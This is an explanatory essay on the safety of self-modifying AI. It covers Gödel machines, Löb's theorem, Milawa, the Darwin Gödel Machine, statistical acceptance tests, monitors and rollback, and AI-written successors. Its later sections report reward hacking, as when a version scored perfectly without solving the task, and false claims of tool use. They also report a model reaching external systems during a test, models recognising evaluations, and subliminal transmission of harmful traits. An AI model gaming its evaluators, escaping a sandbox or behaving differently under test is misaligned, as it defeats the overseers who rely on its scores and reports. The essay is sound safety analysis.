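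A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite. The machine carries it out only if the proof ends with a theorem of this form:

expected reward if the machine switches at time t₁ > expected reward if it does not.

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and preparing the switch take time. If t₁ has already passed when the check finishes, the machine does not switch.

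A machine that does not switch continues to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a machine earns one point for each parcel it sorts, sorts 100 an hour, and has 1,000 hours left. A rewrite that takes an hour to install would raise its speed to 120 an hour, for a total of 119,880 points instead of 100,000. But if ten more hours of searching would produce a program that sorts 150 an hour and also takes an hour to install, waiting for it would earn 149,350 points. The machine should then not install the first rewrite if doing so would end the search. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, the machine may get both improvements. The proof therefore has to cover what the old and new versions would do later, including how they would rewrite themselves.

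### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has a higher expected value than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows almost directly from the condition for making a rewrite. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find one, so a Gödel machine that runs its original program until it is switched off also satisfies it.

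The result also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them rules out flipped bits, the machine may correctly derive that it should remove its error correction. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may also have no proof from the axioms. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and remarks that people could not do much either if no proof existed.

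No full Gödel machine appears to have shown practical gains, and one likely reason is that the proof search is so slow. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks with the technique's length. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique of 15 instructions gets a share of 16^-15, or about one part in 10^18. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search may take about 10^21 steps, which is 37,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, but that factor is about 10^18 in this example. A Gödel machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to use the original searcher to find the first such rewrite.

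The other difficulty is finding suitable axioms. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial program wastes a long time preparing first. A short proof shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. But nobody can write axioms that predict how a software change would affect a household robot's future rewards.

### Löb's theorem

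Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes basic arithmetic and can therefore describe its own proofs. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". If all of T's theorems are true, then □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") holds for every P. Löb's theorem limits which of these statements T itself can prove:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The extended theory then proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" cannot cause a contradiction. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

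Suppose program A runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. A could hand control to program B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. A can prove that B will act only when T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for actions that T already proves safe. A would therefore have to find all those proofs before handing over control, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

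If T's theorems are true, B is as safe as A. An engineer who accepts T can readily draw that conclusion, but A cannot prove within T that B is as safe.

Löb's theorem casts doubt on Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy for a Gödel machine to prove the benefit of making part of its proof searcher twice as fast. A faster searcher is useful only because of the rewrites it will later approve, so a proof that the speed-up helps seems to need the assumption that rewrites with a proof are good ones. Löb's theorem restricts this kind of assumption. It does not refute Schmidhuber's optimality result, which concerns only the rewrites that the machine manages to justify.

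### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. An agent tiles if it can approve a successor of the same kind as itself, which can approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. The *tiling agents* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the required trust as a proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

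One partial remedy is to give the first agent a stronger theory. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom □P → P for every statement P. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. Repeating this gives T₂, T₃ and so on, but each agent can approve only a successor with a weaker theory than its own, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most 100 generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered endless sequences of theories in which each proves that the next one's theorems are true, but each generation still reasons in a weaker theory than the last.

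Another remedy lets every generation use the same theory by adding an unspecified whole number, κ. The plant's controller tries to prove that the plant will stay safe for κ more steps. If its successor proves the same statement, the controller may conclude only that the plant will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The one step before the handover brings the total back to κ, so the controller can approve the successor. This reasoning suits only goals that engineers can divide into steps, such as avoiding an accident. It also relies on κ being greater than zero, which the agents can never prove.

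An agent that trusted its own theory without restriction would have a different problem. Suppose its only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. The agent knows that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Because it trusts such proofs completely, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and leaves the task to its successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares analysed this "procrastination paradox" in 2014 and argued that a good solution must avoid both it and the Löbian obstacle.

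*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) also left open how an agent should choose among rewrites. Yudkowsky writes that finding the best rewrite is impossible, that accepting any rewrite that is good enough is too weak a standard, and that Schmidhuber's rule is underspecified. He adds that the paper's logic fits few real environments besides the inside of a computer chip.

*Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. If it receives information that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90 per cent,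 it should already assign the statement roughly 90 per cent or more. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, which concerns proofs, not degrees of belief.

The result holds in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The result also concerns beliefs, so a designer would still need a rule for turning them into safe decisions about successors. Logical induction makes it plausible that a reasoner can rely on its future conclusions without proving that they are all true, but it does not provide a method for certifying a rewrite.

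### Milawa

Before the tiling-agents paper appeared, the theorem prover Milawa had already replaced its own proof checker with more powerful ones. Jared Davis built Milawa for his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin. Its first checker accepts only tiny logical steps, so it is simple enough for people to inspect, but proofs of interesting theorems become extremely long. Milawa therefore moves through a series of checkers, up to an eleventh level, each accepting larger steps than the one before. A single step at a high level can replace thousands of steps at the lowest.

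Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof of the following statement:

For every formula P, if the new checker accepts a proof of P, then the first checker would accept some proof of P.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement concludes only that a proof of P exists, not that P is true. The statement compares two programs that handle strings of symbols, much as CompCert's theorem compares a source program with its translation. The new checker must accept only formulas that already have a proof in the original logic. This specification stays the same at all eleven levels, so Milawa gains speed and convenience but no new theorems.

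Milawa still has to treat P as a theorem once the new checker has accepted it, without constructing the long proof. Davis built this step into the program as a rule that Milawa does not have to prove sound. Magnus Myreen and Davis justified the rule from outside in 2014, using another theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about the 7,500 lines of machine code that run the Lisp program, to prove that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on this code. The proof assumes that the processor works and that HOL4's own logic is sound, which HOL4 cannot prove about itself.

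The plant's controller could use the same method. Its designers could set a fixed rule that every version must act only on proofs in T. A can prove that B follows this rule, B can prove the same about its own successor, and Löb's theorem does not block either proof. The designers, who accept T, conclude that every version is safe. However, the agent cannot improve its own axioms or work out for itself why the rule leads to safe actions. Fixed axioms may be an advantage for engineers who want to keep control of the specification.

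Milawa's specification was unusually convenient because the original checker defines exactly what counts as a proof, without reference to the outside world. By contrast, specifying that a plant is safe requires a model of its pipes, pressures and people, and a fixed rule would preserve any mistake in that model through every generation.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is much more pessimistic. It argues that no AI can be both general and certifiably safe while it continues to modify itself. Only a "narrow" system, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, could have a lasting safety certificate.

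Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. He asks whether an algorithm can take a program and determine whether the rule preserves its safety status, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. By applying Rice's theorem to this property, he proves that no algorithm can do this for every program if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions.

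His next conclusion, that no algorithm can determine whether the new version will be safe even when the current one is known to be safe, does not follow, because the theorem covers arbitrary programs, including ones whose safety nobody has established. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input. The new version gives the old version's answer to the input 0 and runs forever on any other input, so every safe program becomes unsafe. The hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe, and if we already know that it is, we can conclude that the new version is unsafe.

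A different rule repairs this step. Given a number y, the new version searches upwards from y for the first input to which the old version gives a nonzero answer. For any program M, suppose the old version answers 1 to the input n if M is still running after n steps, and 0 otherwise. The old version always stops, so it is safe. The new version always stops if and only if M runs forever, and by Turing's result no algorithm can determine that for every M. So for some rules, no algorithm can predict the safety of the next version for every program already known to be safe.

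Even with this repair, the claim that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate is false. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with a non-negative number. Each new version adds 1 to the old version's answers, except that if the old version answers 7 to the input 0, the new one always answers −1. A program that always answers 7 becomes unsafe, so the rule meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that starts by always answering 10 will next answer 11, then 12, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every version, and a one-line proof shows that it will be safe forever. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the designers of a self-modifying system only need a method that works for their own.

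A system that makes only provable changes avoids the theorem's limit in a similar way. It proposes a new version of itself with a proof that this version meets the specification, and it switches only if a checker accepts the proof. The checker only has to verify that each step of the given proof follows the rules, not decide whether an arbitrary program meets the specification. If the first version meets the specification and the checker is sound, every later version meets it too.

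Gumbau Mezquita largely concedes this. He writes that if designers restrict the permitted changes, the impossibility result "simply does not apply", though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. He also objects that systems required to attach a proof to each action would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but it is also accepted in CompCert, which can reject a program instead of translating it. The remaining disagreement is about how much a system can still improve under such a restriction, which his theorem does not measure.

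He also argues that having one AI supervise another does not help. An adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. This argument overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Milawa's 2,000-line core can check proofs that it could never have found, and a small checker could likewise check the proofs of a far more capable AI.

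Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. He constructs a program that behaves safely on exactly those inputs and unsafely on all others. When the tested set changes, the program changes with it, so every version passes its tests but is unsafe. This is a valid argument about testing, and it is Dijkstra's objection to treating a mechanism as a black box. It does not apply to a checker that reads the program and a proof about all its inputs.

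The restriction to provable changes is still severe for today's AI systems. Suppose a programming assistant rewrites its own instructions so that it reads error messages before editing a file. The change may well help it fix more bugs, but the assistant cannot prove that it will, because no axioms describe the bugs that users will bring to it. Its developers can only measure whether the new version does better on a set of tasks.

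## Self-modification by testing: the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI-built successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a programming assistant that rewrites its own code and tests the result instead of proving that the change is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 rounds. Tests are far easier to produce than proofs, but they can miss a harmful change, and the chance that they have missed at least one grows with every round. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. At Anthropic, for example, AI now writes most of the new code, including code used to develop later models.

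### How the machine rewrites itself

The machine consists of a language model and a Python program, often called a harness, that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the harness changes; the model's weights stay fixed. The first version had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and replacing them whole. Each round has five steps:

1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
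2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and usually proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising versions attempt 60 or even 200.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The search program prefers parents with high scores and few offspring. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the formula. A version with score s and c offspring is picked with a probability proportional to

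σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A version that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 once it has nine offspring. A version that solves 20 per cent of the tasks and has no offspring has almost the same weight, 0.047. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker versions, which sometimes lead to better ones. The ancestors of the best version included two that scored lower than their parents.

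Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might have made. The machine added an editing tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best one.

### Scores and controls

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives the system a real software project and a description of a problem, then runs hidden tests on its solution. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also ran the machine with parts of the method removed:

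| Version of the method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 20.0 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| Full method | 50.0 per cent | 38.0 per cent |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7 per cent | 30.0 per cent |
| The first version does all the editing | 39.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0 per cent | 14.0 per cent |

The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best version scored lower, at 30.7 per cent. The 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the rest, because the first version scored about the same on them (14.0 per cent) as on the whole benchmark (14.2 per cent). It is more likely that the best version's score on the 50 tasks was partly luck, since the search had tried many versions on those tasks and picked the one that scored highest.

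The improvement from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent is still large, and some of the changes also helped other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best version 59.5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best Polyglot version, the scores rose by only about one percentage point.

### Why the scores rose

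Rong He used the published records of the experiments to test whether the machine improved because it understood its failures. For each change, the search program had usually picked one of the parent version's failed tasks at random. If the machine learned from that failure, the new version should have fixed that task more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 changes, the new version solved the chosen task 12 times, whereas about 16 successes would be expected if the choice of task made no difference.

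A typical change on SWE-bench fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. Rong He then simulated a search in which changes had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. Keeping the archive and preferring high scores still raised the best score to about 51 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that Zhang and colleagues observed. Because the simulation took its settings from the same experiments, it shows only that selection could explain the rise. Self-editing did have one clear advantage. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working version, compared with 33 per cent when the first version did all the editing.

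If the machine improves mainly through selection, the tests largely determine what it becomes, because it keeps any change that raises the score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the method to stop a model from claiming to have used tools when it had not. One version got a perfect score without solving the problem. Such cases were more common when the machine could read the code that calculated the score.

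The experiments had several safeguards. Every version ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and had a strict time limit. The machine could change its own Python code but not the program that chose parents and managed the archive. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded where each one came from. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but the main benchmarks measured only programming ability, so a version that became less safe but programmed just as well would have kept its score.

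### Later versions

Most successors are designed to search more efficiently. The Huxley–Gödel Machine scores a version by how well its descendants perform, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on evidence from several tasks and lines of descent instead of a single failure.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks for the Huxley–Gödel Machine, and 78.3 per cent on SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot for a system by Liu and colleagues. The two systems used different language models, so the scores do not show which search method is better.

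*Hyperagents* (2026), another successor, lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its changes as well as the code that does the tasks. AIDE², also a successor, keeps a rewrite only if it passes an evaluation hidden from the system. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder to raise the score without doing the task, but the system still learns a little about the hidden tests each time it finds out whether a change passed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns that reusing a fixed set of tests can make later versions depend on those tests.

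### Accepting changes by statistical test

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require strong evidence that a new version is better than the old one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. The system may generate changes by any method, but it adopts one only after a fresh test, and the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement must stay below a chosen limit.

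The old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen tasks. A simple form of the test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.25 whenever only the new version succeeds, and multiplies it by 0.75 whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the score after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α.

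To limit the risk over all changes, the k-th test uses

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where δ is the total risk allowed. The sum of these values stays below δ however many tests there are. If δ is 5 per cent, α is 2.5 per cent for the first test, so the total must reach 40, which takes at least 17 wins for the new version. By the tenth test, α is about 0.045 per cent, the total must reach 2,200, and even a version that never loses needs 35 wins.

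In one trial, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose new learning rates. The first proposal won 3,941 comparisons with the old version and lost 954, so the system adopted it. The second had also looked better during development, by 0.4 percentage points, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it.

In a simulation with known answers, a quick check of eight tasks led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The stricter rule led to none in 2,000 runs, but it needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the ordinary 5 per cent level also led to none and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the stricter rule. The stricter rule's total limit gives a guarantee that the ordinary test does not, but this experiment did not show a practical benefit from it.

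Confirming a small improvement takes many tasks. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 240,000 tasks are enough to give the first test a 90 per cent chance of accepting a version that is one percentage point better. More efficient tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200. The requirements also keep getting stricter, so the system will adopt only a finite number of changes if the evidence available for each test is limited in certain ways.

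The guarantee covers the average score on the chosen tasks, not rare disasters, so a version that solves 5 per cent more tasks but deletes a customer's files once in 100,000 uses could pass. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built this kind of test into a larger programming system. With one language model, the system solved 34 of 52 SWE-bench tasks, while a control solved 29. But Sengupta left the test for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so the improvement is not evidence that the test works in practice.

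### Risk over many changes

Yudkowsky favoured proof because small risks add up over many changes. To calculate the total for a system that relies on tests, let p be the probability that a new version causes lasting harm before the next one replaces it. If the risks are independent, the probability of making N changes without lasting harm is (1 − p)^N:

| Risk per change | No lasting harm after 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | Failure-free tests needed per change |
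|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent | 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 3 million |

The last column uses the 3/n bound, which gives 95 per cent confidence. To keep the total risk near 0.1 per cent over 1,000 changes, developers would need to run about three million tests per change without a failure, or three billion in all. Each test would also have to reproduce everything the version might do in use and reveal any lasting harm, and a benchmark task that takes a few minutes does neither.

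However, developers do not have to treat the system as completely new after every change. Changing the wording of an error message is much less risky than changing the code that controls network access, and developers can often show that a change leaves the critical parts untouched. The calculation applies in full only when they cannot show this.

### Rollback and independent checks

Undoing harmful changes also reduces the risk. Suppose 1 per cent of changes are harmful, but a monitor detects 99 per cent of these early enough to restore the previous version without lasting damage. The risk of lasting harm falls to 0.01 per cent per change, and the chance of making 1,000 changes without lasting harm rises from 0.004 per cent to 90 per cent. A second monitor that independently catches 99 per cent of the remaining cases would raise that chance to 99.9 per cent.

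A second monitor helps much less if it tends to miss the same harmful changes as the first. If it misses half of the harmful changes that the first one misses, the risk is one in 20,000 per change, or about 5 per cent over 1,000 changes, which is fifty times the risk with independent monitors. A second language model used to check the first may have this weakness, because language models often make the same mistakes.

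Restoring an old version of the code also does not undo what the new version did outside the system. It cannot recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or reverse a payment that the recipient has spent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends giving such systems as few permissions as possible, only for a limited time, and putting physical or spending limits on actions with serious consequences. Writing itself a payment tool should not give a system permission to spend money.

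If version 40 of a self-modifying system introduces a fault and nobody notices until version 200, developers have to discard or recheck every version descended from version 40. An archive that records each version's parent makes those versions easy to find. But if the system can edit the archive, a faulty version could damage the records that developers need to remove the fault.

### A fixed outer monitor

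*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluator, logs and permission limits strictly outside the part of the system that can change. Engineers can then analyse these components once, instead of after every change, and might prove some of them correct.

Rong He's experiments with small language models suggest that protecting the parts of a system that do ordinary work from being rewritten can also help. The models revised their own written instructions after seeing a question they had answered wrongly. When they could rewrite the line that controlled the length and format of answers, accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points. In a second experiment, with that line fixed, the average loss was at most one point. The experiments differed in other ways, so the fixed line may not explain the whole difference.

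A fixed monitor will still miss the same kinds of harm every time, and a self-modifying system may try thousands of changes. If each proposed change independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm that the monitor cannot detect, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 will do such harm. The risk is higher if the harmful changes score well, because the search will keep them and build on them.

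The barrier around the system can also fail. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. A monitor outside the system provides little protection if the system can reach the computer running the monitor.

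### Faulty and recognised tests

Selection by testing also depends on the tests being correct. In 2026, OpenAI found many faulty tests in two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had used. Of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole benchmark may be much lower, because OpenAI examined only these difficult problems.

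Faulty tests cannot easily explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, since both versions were scored on the same tests. They matter more when the search compares versions with similar scores. Suppose one version correctly solves 52 of 100 tasks, but faulty tests reject four of its solutions, so it scores 48. Another solves 50 but happens to use the function names that the faulty tests require, so it scores 50. The search will rank the second version higher, and repeated selection will favour habits that help pass the faulty tests.

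A more serious problem is that a language model may recognise a test by its unusual details and behave differently. Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The models therefore often had the information they would need to behave better in tests, but the finding does not show that they did so.

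Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 per cent of tests. Testers will see one harmful answer in 2,000 tests and conclude that the model is twenty times safer than it is. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many tests they run. More tests of the same kind do not help, so testers need tests that are closer to normal use, or evidence from inside the model or from monitoring real use.

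### Traits that pass between models

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its language model unchanged. But when one model helps to train another, a harmful trait could pass through the training data, and people might not find it by reading the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a harmless trait and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on these lists, it also came to prefer owls. They found that harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way.

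The effect generally appeared only when the two models started from the same or very similar weights. Training one to imitate the other's output then shifts its weights in a way that tends to make it resemble the other in unrelated respects too. Filtering out every mention of owls does not prevent this, because the numbers carry the trait through small statistical patterns, not through their meaning.

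Inspecting training data can miss traits passed on by the model that generated it, just as inspecting source code can miss what Thompson's corrupted compiler inserts. Developers can reduce this risk by generating the data with an unrelated model, but that would not protect against traits the data expresses openly. They also have to test the new model itself, which again raises the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

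### How much of AI development AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

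The overall effect on research appears to be smaller still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. These figures are compatible. If programming is half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

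Claude does best when people have set the goal and the measure of success. In one project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude agents tried to improve a method by which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

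Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in a research session. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, another Claude model rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

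Claude also reviews proposed code changes at Anthropic. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed, so the estimate may not apply to code that Claude wrote. If the same model writes and reviews a program, the misunderstanding that caused a bug could also keep the model from noticing the bug.

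People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, so this is not yet a system that builds its successor alone. Anthropic considers such a system plausible in the future, and warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

### Safety cases before training continues

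Developers usually do most of their safety testing on a finished model before releasing it. Testing then is too late if the model can do harm during training or while employees use it to build the next one. eWeek reported that in August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs.

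*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The argument can combine tests, proofs, design reviews and experience with similar systems, so it does not have to rely on a benchmark score.

A safety case for training has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Tests done midway through a run are limited evidence of how the model will behave at the end, because its weights keep changing. The case would therefore have to rely more on components that stay the same, such as the sandbox, permissions, monitors and the means of stopping the run. Developers could also divide the run into stages short enough that the model is unlikely to gain a dangerous ability during any one of them, and repeat the tests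 before each stage. Nobody can yet predict such gains precisely, so the length of a stage would need a safety margin.

The value of a safety case depends largely on who judges it. The assessors at Sizewell B decided that the evidence did not support the reliability originally required of the software. A safety case for a training run would provide a similar check only if its assessors had access to the evidence and the authority to keep the run stopped.
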